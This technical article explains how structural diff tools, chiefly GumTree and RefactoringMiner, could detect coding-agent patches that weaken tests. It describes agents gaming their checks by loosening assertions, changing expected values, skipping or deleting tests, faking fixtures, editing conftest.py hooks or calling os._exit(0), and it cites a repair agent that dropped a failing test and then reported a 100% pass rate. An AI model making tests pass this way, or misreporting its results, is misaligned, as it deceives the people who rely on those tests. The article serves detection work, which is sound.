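# Structural diffs for detecting coding-agent patches that weaken tests

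## What it means to weaken a test, and what a diff records

A structural diff compares two versions of a source file by their syntax trees, the nested program elements that a parser builds from the text, whereas an ordinary diff compares them line by line. Structural diffs were first used to help people read or study code changes. A newer use is to check the work of coding agents, AI systems that write, edit and run software with little supervision. An agent can make a failing test pass by repairing the program or by changing the test so that it accepts the faulty program. The test run reports success in both cases, but a rule that searches the differences between the two syntax trees for a deleted check or a newly disabled test might tell them apart automatically. No published trial seems to have run GumTree, the best-known structural diff tool, on agents' test edits, so most of the evidence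 for this use is indirect.

### The loop between agent and tests

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explained how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The agent software sends the user's request and some standing instructions to a language model. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command. If it requests a tool call, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a final message for the user.

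A coding agent can work in a loop until its tests pass. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its coding agent, Claude Code, advises users to supply a check that returns pass or fail. The agent does the work, runs the check, reads the result and tries again until the check passes. Users can enforce this with a script that stops the agent from finishing while the check fails, although Claude Code overrides the script after it has blocked the agent eight times in a row.

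The tests usually sit in the same folder as the program, and an agent can edit both with the same tools. The loop ends when the tests pass, whichever file changed. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), a study of pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), notes that agents have made failing tests pass by editing the expected values or deleting the tests. A useful check has to look at what a test edit did, because agents often edit tests for ordinary reasons. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23% of agents' commits added or modified test files, compared with 13% of other commits.

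### The parts of a test

Suppose an online shop has a `Cart` class, and its developers test the class with pytest, a widely used testing tool for Python:

```python
from decimal import Decimal
import pytest
from shop import Cart

@pytest.fixture
def cart():
    c = Cart()
    c.add("book", Decimal("9.99"))
    c.add("mug", Decimal("10.00"))
    return c

def test_total(cart):
    assert cart.total() == Decimal("19.99")
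```

The function under `@pytest.fixture` is a fixture, which is code or data that sets up the state a test runs in. According to pytest's *About fixtures*, a test receives a fixture when one of its parameters has the fixture's name, which is why `test_total` receives a filled cart. The last line is an assertion, a statement that makes the test fail when a condition is false.

An oracle is whatever in a test decides whether it passes or fails. The most common form is an assertion, but a test can also expect a particular exception or check how the program used a mock object (a stand-in for a real component). *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978.

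The outcome also depends on things outside these thirteen lines. A skip marker is an annotation or call that keeps a test from running or from counting as a failure. Runner configuration means files such as `conftest.py` or `pytest.ini`, which control which tests run and how pytest reports them. When the run ends, the process returns a number called its exit status, which is typically the only result an automated build reads. According to pytest's *Exit codes*, 0 means that pytest collected tests and all of them passed, 1 that some failed, and 5 that it collected none.

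If `total()` mistakenly rounds each price to a whole number before adding, it returns 20.00, the test fails, and the exit status is 1. The correct fix is to remove the rounding.

### A definition by sets

Let P(T) be the set of all programs that pass test T, where T includes the assertions, fixtures and runner configuration. A changed test T′ is weaker than T when every program that passes T also passes T′, and at least one program that fails T passes T′. Formally, P(T) is a proper subset of P(T′).

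Changing `==` to `>=` in the cart test fits this definition. Every program that returns 19.99 still passes, and so does the buggy one that returns 20.00. Changing `"19.99"` to `"20.00"` does not fit it, because the edit replaces the requirement: the new test accepts only programs that return 20.00, all of which the old test rejected. This can be worse than weakening, since the new test accepts the faulty program and also rejects the correct one.

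It can also be legitimate, if the shop has decided to charge round sums. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) allows for this by defining a test's expected result separately for each revision of the software. The paper suggests that, in practice, the author of the pull request, who may be a machine, decides what that result should be. This is awkward when the author is an agent whose work the test was supposed to check.

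The set definition has a close published relative. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, treat an oracle o as a predicate on a test t and a program p, true when p passes. For a given program, oracle o₁ has at least the power of o₂ over a set of tests if, for every t in that set,

o₁(t, p) ⇒ o₂(t, p).

Oracle o₁ detects every fault that o₂ detects. Their comparison fixes the program and varies the tests, while the set definition applies the same implication to all programs. Their result that adding assertions never lowers an oracle's power carries over directly. So deleting an assertion that has no side effects either enlarges the set of accepted programs or leaves it unchanged. The set is unchanged if the assertion was redundant, as `assert cart.total() > 0` would be beside the existing check.

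Staats and colleagues limit their comparison to oracles that never reject a correct program, and they concede that real ones sometimes do. Their example is an oracle that expects exactly 1⅓ and rejects an output of 1.3334, though the users would be happy with it. Loosening that test weakens it by the set definition but is still the right thing to do, so calling an edit weakening describes its effect and leaves open whether it was justified.

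No tool can apply the definition in every case. Suppose the cart test had a second assertion that simulates an arbitrary computation for `cart.count()` steps and fails if the computation finishes within them. Deleting this assertion would let new programs pass if the computation eventually finishes, and would let in none otherwise. A tool that always recognised weakening would therefore solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can. This example is contrived, and the effect of `>=` on the cart test is easy to see, but real tests can call helper code of any complexity, so practical tools look for syntactic signs, which are visible edits that often accompany weakening.

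### Four kinds of edit

The most direct way to get the rounding bug past the cart test is to delete or loosen the assertion. Without the assertion, `test_total` passes for any program that can fill a cart. A loosened assertion, such as `assert cart.total() is not None`, still resembles a check. A tool should treat a changed expected value like these edits, even though it replaces the requirement, because it occurs in the same place and raises the same question for the author.

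A patch can weaken a test without rewording its assertion, by skipping or removing the test. The line `@pytest.mark.skip` above `test_total` keeps it from running. The marker `xfail` lets it run but records a failure as expected. By default, according to pytest's *How to use skip and xfail*, neither an expected failure nor an unexpected pass fails the suite, so a test with this marker accepts every program. With `strict=True`, an unexpected pass counts as a failure, so the test accepts only the programs it used to reject. A rule that treats all `xfail` markers alike would miss this difference. A variable named `pytestmark` can also skip a whole file, and a call to `pytest.skip()` can skip a test from inside the test or its setup code.

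Deleting a failing test is cruder, and it works best in a large suite, where the other tests still pass and the run exits with status 0. If the deleted test was the only one, the run exits with status 5. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes a repair agent that dropped a navigation test after failing several times to fix it, then reported a 100% pass rate for the rest.

An altered fixture is harder to judge. The `cart` function could return a stand-in object whose `total()` always gives 19.99. The assertion would stay the same, but the test would never run the shop's code and every program would pass, so this is weakening in the strict sense. If the agent instead changes the book's price to 10.00 and the expected total to 20.00, correct programs and the rounding program both pass, so the test no longer catches the rounding bug. But a program that returns 19.99 for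 every cart passed the old test and fails the new one. Neither test's set of passing programs contains the other's, so the definition can't rank the two tests, even though most reviewers would want to see the edit.

Most fixture edits are presumably harmless. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 6,728 agent patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and found that 15.1% of the 11,640 separate test edits changed helpers or fixtures. Mocks, which stand in for real objects, are also common. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* found new mocks in 36% of agents' test commits and 26% of non-agent test commits.

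The remaining kind of edit changes the exit behaviour or the reporting, and may leave the test file untouched. pytest automatically loads `conftest.py` and calls any hooks in it, which are functions with reserved names that run at fixed points. The pytest hook reference lists one hook that can filter tests out of the run, one that creates the report of each test's result, and one that returns the exit code for the whole command. A few lines in `conftest.py` can make the failing cart test be recorded as a pass. A blunter method is to call Python's `os._exit(0)` before the assertion, which immediately ends the process with status zero. Hooks have many legitimate uses, so a change to `conftest.py` is only a reason to read the change.

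### What a line diff records

Developers normally see such edits in a line diff, which treats each version of a file as a sequence of lines. The algorithm searches for the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of lines that appears in both versions in the same order, with gaps allowed. Old lines outside the series count as removed, and new lines outside it count as added. If an agent changes `==` to `>=` in the cart file, twelve of the thirteen lines match, and the diff shows one line removed and one added.

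A diff can often pair the lines of two versions in several ways, and the choice affects what the reader sees. Git uses Eugene Myers's algorithm by default. *How Different Are Different diff Algorithms in Git?* (Nugroho, Hata and Matsumoto, 2019) points out that this algorithm frequently pairs blank lines and brackets, which can separate a changed line from its replacement. Git's Histogram option pairs the rarest lines first. In the paper's manual comparison of 377 sampled changes, Histogram described code changes better in 62.6% of files and Myers in 16.9%. Test files often repeat the same setup calls and near-identical assertions across functions, so their diffs seem likely to contain poor pairings.

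Even with better pairing, a line diff contains only the information in its lines. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *BDiff* that the traditional algorithms express every change as deletions and insertions, so a moved block appears as unrelated removals and additions. The output also doesn't record whether a line is an assertion, a comment or part of a long string.

Lu and colleagues list several good reasons why line diffs remain the default: they are fast, work on any text file, and do not need a separate parser for each language and language version. The last point matters for test weakening because a Python parser cannot read `pytest.ini`.

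### Syntax trees, and two meanings of "semantic diff"

A parser turns program text into an abstract syntax tree, in which each node is a program element and its children are the parts of that element. In simplified form, the tree for the cart assertion is:

```
Assert
└── Compare
    ├── Call: cart.total()
    ├── Operator: ==
    └── Call: Decimal
        └── Constant: "19.99"
```

Spacing and line breaks have no nodes of their own. A structural diff pairs the nodes of the old tree with those of the new one and reports what differs, so each difference comes with the type of the element and its place in the program. Five edits to the cart test show how much this adds:

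| Edit | Line diff | Change in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| `==` becomes `>=` | 1 removed, 1 added | A comparison inside an assertion has a new operator |
| `"19.99"` becomes `"20.00"` | 1 removed, 1 added | A constant inside an assertion has a new value |
| `@pytest.mark.skip` goes above the test | 1 added | The test function has a new decorator |
| The assertion goes inside a `try` block that ignores `AssertionError` | 1 removed, 4 added | The same assertion has a new parent |
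| The assertion's line is split over three lines | 1 removed, 3 added | None |

The first two edits have the same shape when shown as line diffs, though one weakens the test and the other replaces its requirement. The `try` block edit removes one assertion line and adds one, so a script that counts those lines would report no lost assertions, even though the test can no longer fail on a wrong total. In the tree, the assertion sits under a node that catches and ignores its failures, and a rule can check for that.

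Programmers often call this kind of comparison a "semantic diff", a term with at least two meanings. It can mean a tool that uses syntax, which can distinguish an assertion from a comment but does not analyse what the code does when it runs. It can also mean a tool that compares behaviour. Horwitz, in *Identifying the Semantic and Textual Differences Between Two Versions of a Program*, complained that text comparators do not take program behaviour into account, and offered a technique for classifying each changed component as a semantic or merely a textual change. Jackson and Ladd (1994), in *Semantic Diff*, described a tool that analyses two versions of a procedure and reports differences in their observable inputs and outputs. Their tool reports no difference when a local variable is renamed, whereas a syntax tree records the new name. Fowler (2004), in *Semantic Diff*, used the phrase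 more loosely, for a diff that would identify the purpose of a change.

Another way to compare the behaviour of the old and new versions of a test is to run both against the same set of programs. Mutation testing creates these programs by introducing small, deliberate faults into the original program. *Oracle Strength*, a measure in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), uses this idea. For each value that a test should check, the method creates a faulty program, or mutant, that changes the value. The test scores 1 if one of its oracles catches the mutant, and 0 if the mutant survives or the test fails for an incidental reason.

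A mutant that the old cart test rejects and the new one accepts would prove only half of the set definition, because the new test must also accept everything the old one did. The change from 19.99 to 20.00, for example, lets in the rounding bug but rejects code that returns 19.99. Running mutants also takes a working build and many test runs, while a structural diff needs only two files that parse.

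## How tree differencing works: the GumTree algorithm

A structural diff tool first matches nodes in the old tree to their corresponding nodes in the new one. The resulting set of pairs is called the mapping. The tool then uses the mapping to derive an edit script, a list of insert, delete, update and move operations that turns the old tree into the new one. *Fine-grained and Accurate Source Code Differencing* (Falleri, Morandat et al., 2014) introduced GumTree and concentrated on the mapping, because a good algorithm for deriving the script already existed.

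The mapping matters for a check on test edits because it determines how the tool describes an edit. If the tool pairs the old assertion with the new one, it reports an assertion whose contents changed. Otherwise, it reports one deleted assertion and one new assertion. The same two files could produce either report, so anyone who writes a rule for this output needs to know roughly how the pairing works.

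### Why tools do not compute the shortest script

Valid scripts are easy to find, since a tool can always delete every old node and insert every new one. Tool builders usually prefer short scripts because they consider them easier to understand, so the obvious approach is to compute the shortest one.

In 1989, Zhang and Shasha published a well-known algorithm that does this with insertions, deletions and updates. Even the fastest such algorithm that Falleri and colleagues cite takes time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes, so doubling the size of a file multiplies the running time by about eight. Like line diffs, these algorithms cannot express a move. If the script may contain moves, finding the shortest one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

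Falleri and colleagues ran GumTree and RTED, an optimal algorithm that does not use moves, on 1,794 file changes from Jenkins, a build server written in Java, and jQuery, a JavaScript library. RTED ran out of memory on 82 of them and took more than ten seconds on another 206. GumTree had neither problem on any file, and its average times were 20 milliseconds for Jenkins and 74 for jQuery. RTED's extra computation did not reliably produce shorter scripts either. In a separate set of 12,792 comparisons, GumTree's script was longer than RTED's in 17% of cases and shorter in 24%, presumably because one move can replace many deletions and insertions.

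Practical tools therefore use heuristics. In 1996, Chawathe and colleagues published an influential algorithm for comparing LaTeX documents. It could detect moves, but it assumed that each leaf of the tree holds a lot of text, such as a sentence. In source code, a leaf is often a single name or number.

ChangeDistiller, published in 2007, got round this by treating each statement as a leaf. Fluri, Würsch and colleagues (2025) recall in *A Retrospective of ChangeDistiller* that most earlier methods had treated code as text. ChangeDistiller still compares text, but only within statements. Mangold explains in *Accelerating AST Based Code Differencing* that it scores two statements by the pairs of adjacent characters they share, then matches the enclosing blocks by how many of their children match. By this measure, `assert cart.total() == Decimal("19.99")` and `assert cart.total()` have a similarity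 of 36/56, or 0.64. A tool of this kind would probably report one updated statement, which is true but does not show that the comparison was removed.

GumTree works on the full tree, down to single names and operators. Its search for identical subtrees closely resembles an algorithm for XML files that Cobéna and colleagues published in 2002. *Analyzing Iterative Improvements to Structural Code Diffs* (Mejer, 2025) traces GumTree's whole design to that algorithm. Falleri and colleagues wanted an edit script that reflects what the developer did, rather than the shortest possible one, so they modelled GumTree on how people compare two files. People look for the largest unchanged pieces, work out which containers those pieces belong to, and then examine what is left.

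### Finding identical subtrees

Suppose an agent tries to get the rounding bug past the cart test by changing `assert cart.total() == Decimal("19.99")` to `assert cart.total()`. The new test passes for any total that is not zero. In simplified form, the two assertions have these trees:

```
Before                          After

Assert                          Assert
└── Compare                     └── Call
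    ├── Call                        ├── Name: cart
    │   ├── Name: cart              └── Name: total
    │   └── Name: total
    ├── Operator: ==
    └── Call
        ├── Name: Decimal
        └── Constant: "19.99"
```

Each node has a type, such as `Name`, and some also have a value, such as `cart`. A real parser would produce more nodes than this, which would change the scores below somewhat.

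GumTree begins with a top-down search for identical subtrees, which have the same structure, types and values. It starts with the roots of both files. If they differ, it opens the taller one and adds its children to the list of subtrees to compare. It always compares the tallest remaining subtrees first. Each subtree has a hash, a short number computed from its contents, so comparing two subtrees takes constant time. In the cart file, the imports and the fixture match quickly because the agent did not change them. The test function differs, so GumTree keeps opening it until it reaches the call `cart.total()`, which is the same in both versions. It then maps the nodes for the call, `cart` and `total` to their counterparts in the other version.

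The search uses a minimum height to ignore very small subtrees. Height is the number of levels, so a single node has height 1 and the call has height 2. Falleri and colleagues recommend a minimum of 2 because a common name like `cart` would otherwise match throughout the file. Their pseudocode, read literally, accepts only subtrees taller than the minimum, but their worked example matches subtrees of height 2, so the minimum seems to be inclusive.

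Tests often repeat the same call, so a subtree can match several identical ones. GumTree maps unique matches first, then ranks the ambiguous ones by how similar their parents are. Suppose the old test also contained `assert cart.total() > 0`, and the agent replaced both assertions with `assert cart.total()`. The new call could pair with either of the old ones. No descendants of the parents have been mapped yet, so both candidates score zero and the choice depends on the sort order. GumTree then arbitrarily reports one of the old assertions as changed and the other as deleted.

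### Matching the containers

The next phase works from the bottom up. For each unmatched node in the old tree that has children, GumTree looks for a container in the new tree that has the same type, has no partner yet and shares some mapped descendants with it. It scores each candidate with the Dice coefficient, a standard measure of overlap between two sets:

dice(a, b) = 2 × (number of a's descendants mapped to descendants of b) / (descendants of a + descendants of b).

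The score is 1 if every descendant has a partner in the other container and 0 if none does. GumTree takes the best candidate and maps the pair if the score is above a threshold. Falleri and colleagues recommend 0.5, reasoning that two containers with less than half of their nodes in common are probably different things.

In the example, the old `Compare` node has no possible partner, since the new assertion contains no comparison. The old `Assert` node has eight descendants and the new one has three, all of them mapped. The score is

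2 × 3 / (8 + 3) = 6/11 ≈ 0.55,

so GumTree maps the two assertions to each other.

This was a close call. With one more node in the old assertion, the score would be exactly 0.5, which does not exceed the threshold. Suppose the shop wraps its amounts in a `Money` class, so the old line was `assert cart.total() == Money(Decimal("19.99"))`. This adds a call node and the name `Money`, and the score becomes

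2 × 3 / (10 + 3) = 6/13 ≈ 0.46.

The agent made the same edit, and the new assertion is just as weak, but this time the old and new assertions do not match. The formula does not measure how severe the edit is. The score is lower when the agent removes a more detailed expected value.

### Recovery

GumTree can still pair the assertions in a step called recovery. Whenever it maps two containers, it searches their descendants for missed pairs, excluding those that already have partners. If few enough remain on each side, the 2014 version runs RTED on them and keeps every resulting pair whose nodes have the same type. This limits RTED, which takes cubic time, to small trees, and the worst-case running time of the whole method grows with the square of the number of nodes.

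If the test with the `Money` assertion also has several lines that the agent left alone, the old and new function bodies share enough nodes to match. Recovery then examines the unmatched nodes inside them, finds one assertion on each side, and normally pairs the two. In a test with only one line, the function body scores only 6/15, or 0.40, and GumTree must look further up the tree for a matching container.

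GumTree attempts recovery only if the remainder is small enough, and Falleri and colleagues recommend a limit of 100 nodes. An agent that rewrites much of a long test can easily leave a larger remainder, in which case GumTree would skip recovery for that container and the assertions could remain unpaired.

### From mapping to edit script

Once the mapping is complete, GumTree uses the algorithm from Chawathe's 1996 paper to derive the script. The operations follow from the mapping:

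- If an old node has no partner, the script deletes it.
- If a new node has no partner, the script inserts it.
- If two partners have different values, the script updates the old value.
- If two partners have parents that are not partners, or their order among their siblings has changed, the script moves the node.

A move takes the whole subtree along, while a deletion removes a single leaf. Removing a long expression therefore takes one deletion for each node, starting from the bottom. For the cart assertion, the possible scripts are:

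| Old assertion | Are the assertions paired? | Script |
|---|---|---|
| `assert cart.total() == Decimal("19.99")` | Yes, with a score of 0.55 | Move the call, delete 5 nodes |
| `assert cart.total() == Money(Decimal("19.99"))` | Yes, through recovery | Move the call, delete 7 nodes |
| `assert cart.total() == Money(Decimal("19.99"))` | No | Insert an assertion, move the call into it, delete 8 nodes |

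The five deleted nodes are the comparison, its operator, and the three nodes of `Decimal("19.99")`. When GumTree leaves the assertions unpaired, the eight deleted nodes include the old assertion. The top-down search has already paired the call, so the script records it as moving from the old assertion to the new one.

Falleri and colleagues illustrate GumTree with a Java method that returns `"Foo!"` when its argument is 0. The new version makes the method private instead of public, returns `"Bar"` for 0, and adds a branch that returns `"Foo!"` for −1. GumTree's edit script has seven insertions, one update for the changed visibility, and one move of the old return statement into the new branch. A line diff would show two lines removed and three added, but not that the return statement had moved.

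The parser also affects the script, because GumTree only pairs nodes of the same type. In the Java trees that Falleri and colleagues use, an operator is the value of a comparison node, so changing `==` to `>=` is an update. Python's standard parser gives each comparison operator its own node type, so a tool built on it would report a deletion and an insertion. Martinez, Falleri and Monperrus (2020), in *Hyperparameter Optimization for AST Differencing*, note that GumTree can represent Java code in four ways, and that the choice affects the script.

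GumTree also produces unnecessary deletions and insertions on real code. In one example from Martinez and colleagues, a developer of the text editor jEdit changed the types of two variables from `ArrayList` to `List`. Two updates would have described this change, but GumTree, with its default settings, deleted both declarations, inserted new ones and moved the variable names into them. In a file from Log4J, a Java logging library, it deleted the words `public`, `class` and `Interpreter` and then reinserted them.

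### Default settings and the simple variant

The recommended values in the 2014 paper differ from the defaults that Martinez and colleagues found in version 2.1.2 of the tool, from July 2020:

| Setting | 2014 paper | Version 2.1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum height of an identical subtree | 2 | 1 |
| Similarity that two containers must exceed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Maximum size for optimal recovery | 100 nodes | 1,000 nodes |

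The minimum heights may differ only because they are counted differently. Martinez and colleagues define height as the length of the path from a leaf to the top of the subtree. If length means the number of steps, a single node has height 0 and the call `cart.total()` has height 1. The larger maximum size is a real change, which lets GumTree attempt recovery in much larger functions but increases running times.

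*Fine-grained, accurate and scalable source differencing* (Falleri and Martinez, 2024) replaces optimal recovery with a faster heuristic. Across four datasets of Java and Python changes, the median script was 50% smaller than with the original GumTree, and the total speedup was between 50 and 281 times. The heuristic can produce shorter scripts because the optimal algorithm ignores moves and does not run above the size limit, whereas the heuristic needs no limit.

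The new version, GumTree simple, keeps the top-down search but changes what happens after two containers match. *Scalable Structural Code Diffs* (van Seventer, 2025) describes three steps. First, GumTree simple looks among the unmatched children of the two containers for identical subtrees in the same order. Second, it looks for subtrees with the same structure but different leaf values, which helps find updates. Third, if a node type occurs only once among the children on each side, it pairs those two nodes and repeats the process inside them. *Efficiently Optimizing Hyperparameters for the Gumtree Hybrid Code Differencing Algorithm within HyperAST* (Nitters, 2025) points out that the search for identical subtrees in the first step has no minimum size, so even single names can match.

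The first two steps leave the `Money` assertion unpaired because the old version contains a comparison and the new one only a call. The last step pairs the two versions if each version of the test has just one assertion. If the agent loosened two assertions in the same test, neither would be the only node of its type, and this step would leave both unpaired. Optimal recovery avoids this problem, though it might pair the wrong assertions when several are similar. A hybrid version uses optimal recovery for small subtrees and the heuristic for large ones.

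Assertions may not need recovery at all in these variants, because the similarity threshold changes too. According to Martinez and colleagues, the simple and hybrid versions compute it for each pair of containers:

threshold(a, b) = 1 / (1 + log(descendants of a + descendants of b)).

With natural logarithms, the threshold is 0.29 for the original cart assertion and 0.28 for the `Money` version. Their scores of 0.55 and 0.46 are above these thresholds, so both match. The old assertion would need 23 descendants before the pair failed to match. But van Seventer used a fixed threshold of 0.5 when he tested his own port of GumTree simple, so two tools that use "GumTree simple" can describe the same test edit differently.

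The best fixed threshold is not obvious. In an earlier version of their paper, Martinez and colleagues tried 2,025 configurations on 100,000 pairs of Java files. With GumTree's default Java parser, the configuration that gave the shortest scripts on average had a similarity threshold of 0.1. In the later version, which used different data, tuning shortened the script in 21.8% of cases. A threshold of 0.1 would pair the old and new cart assertions in both examples. It would also pair assertions that share little more than one call, so a tool might present a replaced check as a small change to the same check. Short scripts are probably easier to read, but nobody chose these settings to detect weakened tests.

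### What this means for a rule that reads the script

The simplest rule for finding lost assertions warns whenever a script deletes an `Assert` node. It would miss the original cart edit, where the assertion survives but loses its contents, and would catch the `Money` version only if GumTree failed to pair the assertions. A rule that looks for a deleted comparison inside a surviving assertion would catch the cart edit but miss edits where the script deletes the whole assertion. An agent could evade either rule without knowing anything about GumTree, because the length of the expected value may be enough to determine whether GumTree pairs the assertions.

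False alarms arise in the same way. The Dice coefficient is symmetric, so changing `assert cart.total()` to `assert cart.total() == Money(Decimal("19.99"))` also scores 0.46. Unless recovery pairs the assertions, the script deletes the old one and inserts the stricter one. A rule that checks only for deletions would then flag a change that improved the test.

A better rule would use the mapping and both trees as well as the script. In the unpaired `Money` example, the call to `cart.total()` moves from the deleted assertion into the inserted one. The rule could treat this move as evidence that the two assertions correspond, and compare them as if GumTree had paired them. It could also list the assertions in each version of the test directly from the trees, which does not depend on any threshold. This would show that each version has one assertion, and that only the old one compares the total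 with anything.

The rule has to check where assertions move, even when the edit script deletes nothing. For example, when an agent wraps the cart assertion in a `try` block, GumTree maps the whole assertion in the top-down search, and the script inserts the block and moves the assertion into it.

The original GumTree can also produce a different mapping when the old and new versions swap places, as Hoste (2025) showed in *Evaluating Stable Tree Differencing with Gumtree and HyperDiff*. It goes through the containers of one tree in order and matches each to the best partner still available. If an agent merges two assertions into one, GumTree may match the new assertion to the first of the old ones, even though the second resembles it more. The script would then report the wrong assertion as deleted. A variant called GumTree Stable avoids this by pairing two containers only if each is the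 other's best match. The mistake is harmless for a rule that only counts lost assertions, but it would send a reviewer reading the warning to the wrong line.

GumTree also compares one pair of files at a time. If a developer moves `test_total` to another test file, the script for the old file deletes the test and the script for the new file inserts it. Falleri and colleagues left cross-file changes to future work, so a rule built on the 2014 method would have to search the other files in the patch before reporting the test as lost.

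## Benchmarks of diff accuracy

Until 2024, no benchmark of correct mappings existed, so researchers usually judged a diff tool by the length of its edit scripts. Martinez and colleagues tuned GumTree by script length for the same reason. Mejer also used this measure in a 2025 thesis at Delft University of Technology, which compared GumTree's optimal recovery, the newer heuristic in GumTree simple and the older XML algorithm on 2,045 pairs of Java files. Each refinement improved the scripts or the running times. Mejer also found that tree size barely predicted the running time of GumTree's optimal version (a correlation of 0.01 to 0.14, depending on its settings), which is a drawback for a check that has to run on every patch.

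A short edit script can still be wrong. In a commit to Buck, Facebook's build tool, a developer moved almost all of the method `getAllPaths()` into a new method, `getAllPathsWork()`, and had the old method call the new one. GumTree paired the old method with the new one because this required fewer moves. Its diff is shorter than the correct one, but it looks as if the developer had renamed the method and then written another one under the old name.

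### A benchmark checked by hand

The Buck example comes from Alikhanifard and Tsantalis (2024), who built the first benchmark of correct mappings along with a new diff tool. The benchmark covers 988 commits to open-source Java projects. Of these, 800 are bug fixes from Defects4J, a collection that researchers use to evaluate automatic program repair. The other 188 are refactoring commits, in which developers reorganised code, ideally without changing what it does. The bug fixes mostly change a few lines in one method. The refactoring commits change about eight times as large a share of their files and often move code between methods.

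For each commit, Alikhanifard and Tsantalis ran six tools and inspected the diffs. If a tool had produced a fully correct diff, they used that diff as the reference. Otherwise, they combined the correct parts of several diffs and added any pairs that every tool had missed. One author decided the clear cases alone, and the two discussed the others. If the two could not agree, their research group voted. Only 33 commits were debatable. The process took six person-months.

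A correct mapping here is the one that best reflects what the developer did. The criteria included whether neighbouring statements stayed together and whether renames were consistent, and commit messages were read to find out what the developer intended. Another criterion was how clear and natural the diff looked, which is a matter of taste.

The same two people built the benchmark and the tool that does best on it, and they acknowledge that some bias may remain. One of their benchmark criteria resembles a rule in the tool, as both favour the match whose neighbours also match when a statement has several possible matches. But the benchmark doesn't favour everything the team has written, since the previous version of their tool produced a perfect diff for only 53.5% of commits, fewer than any other tool.

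### How RefactoringMiner pairs code

The new tool is version 3.0 of RefactoringMiner, which detects refactorings in Java code. GumTree pairs nodes by type and similarity and uses no other information about the language. RefactoringMiner first pairs the classes, methods and fields whose signatures (for a method, its name and parameter types) are the same in both versions. Next, it compares the statements of the remaining methods to find renamed ones. It then looks for renamed classes, and finally for methods that moved to another class, even one in another file.

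RefactoringMiner pairs statements by swapping the parts that differ, such as a variable name or an argument, wherever the syntax allows it. Two statements are a possible pair if the swaps make their text identical. The tool uses no similarity threshold, so the length of an assertion's expected value should matter less than it does in GumTree. Pairing depends instead on which swaps the tool supports, and version 3.0 can pair some statements that version 2.0 could not. If a statement could pair with several others, the tool compares their neighbours, nesting and wording. This is probably common, since 76% of the benchmark's commits contain identical repeated statements.

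RefactoringMiner also follows method calls. Suppose three Java tests contain the same two assertions, and an agent moves these into a helper method that all three tests call. GumTree gives each node at most one partner, so it can pair the helper's two assertions with only two of the original six. The other four appear to be deleted, or GumTree pairs them with unrelated code. RefactoringMiner detects that each test now calls a new method and compares the missing assertions with that method's body once for each call, so all six have a partner. Across the benchmark, RefactoringMiner found 98.4% of the pairs in which a node has more than one partner, while the two versions of GumTree each found about 10%.

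Structural diffs can track most code that moves between files, even though GumTree compares one file at a time. RefactoringMiner found 99.6% of the pairs of matching code in different files and reported no false ones. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis also added a second pass to GumTree, which compares the unmatched nodes of all the files in a commit. This version found about 97% of the pairs, but 9–10% of those it reported were wrong. A rule could therefore recognise most tests that a developer has moved to another file and avoid reporting them as deleted.

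### Overall scores

The benchmark uses three standard measures. Precision is the share of a tool's reported pairs that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct pairs that it reports. The F-score combines them:

F = 2 × correct pairs / (2 × correct pairs + false pairs + missed pairs).

If a tool reports eight pairs, six of them correct, and misses four other correct pairs, its precision is 6/8, or 0.75, its recall is 6/10, or 0.60, and its F-score is 12/18, or 0.67. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis left out methods and other elements that a commit did not change, because every tool pairs these correctly and including them would inflate the scores.

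At the level of whole statements, RefactoringMiner has an F-score of 99.7%, and both GumTree simple and the original GumTree, which version 3.0 calls "greedy", have 94.2%. These scores depend on whether a tool pairs the right assertions, but not on whether it also pairs the parts inside them. Changing `==` to `>=` happens below this level, so the finer scores are more relevant. *Source code diff revolution*, a set of slides about the same benchmark, adds figures for iASTMapper, a tool from 2023. The F-scores below combine the precision and recall in the slides, and the last column shows how often a tool made no mistake in a whole commit:

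| Tool | Bug fixes | Refactoring commits | All commits | Perfect diffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefactoringMiner 3.0 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 82.9% |
| iASTMapper | 98.7% | 85.0% | 94.8% | not given |
| GumTree 3.0 simple | 98.1% | 78.9% | 92.6% | 52.8% |
| GumTree 3.0 greedy | 95.2% | 76.5% | 89.8% | 15.6% |

When an agent only loosens one assertion in a test, the change is much like a small bug fix, which all four tools handle well. Rewriting a test file and dropping a check is more like a refactoring commit, where GumTree simple misses more than a quarter of the correct pairs. Such rewrites are also harder for people to review, so an automatic warning would be most useful there.

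GumTree simple has an F-score above 92%, but the perfect-diff column shows that it makes at least one mistake in almost half of the commits. This matters because a rule about a lost assertion may depend on just one of the hundreds of pairs a commit can contain.

Diff tools can make many mistakes even on simple edits. When a developer renamed a variable, GumTree simple found only 21% of the correct pairs in the affected code, and about half of the pairs it reported there were wrong. RefactoringMiner's precision and recall were both above 98%. If an agent renames `cart` to `basket` throughout a Java test, the rename changes every assertion that uses the variable, but the test is exactly as strict as before.

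Speed is not a strong reason to prefer the less accurate tools. RefactoringMiner took less than 800 milliseconds for each bug fix. Its median time was 2.5 times that of GumTree simple on bug fixes and 4.8 times on refactoring commits. GumTree greedy was slower than both, and Alikhanifard and Tsantalis recommend that GumTree's developers stop using it as the default.

### What mapping errors do to a report about an assertion

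Some errors only make a diff harder to read, while others would hide a lost assertion. The effect depends on whether the error leads to a redundant, spurious, arbitrary or ghost change in the edit script:

| Fault | What the script contains | Effect on a report about an assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant change | Several operations where fewer would do, such as deleting and reinserting the same code | An assertion that survived appears to be lost |
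| Spurious change | An edit that links two unrelated elements | A deleted assertion appears to be edited or moved |
| Arbitrary change | One of several equally plausible pairings | The number of lost assertions is right, but the warning may point to the wrong one |
| Ghost change | A change that the developer did not make | A test that kept its name appears to be renamed or new |

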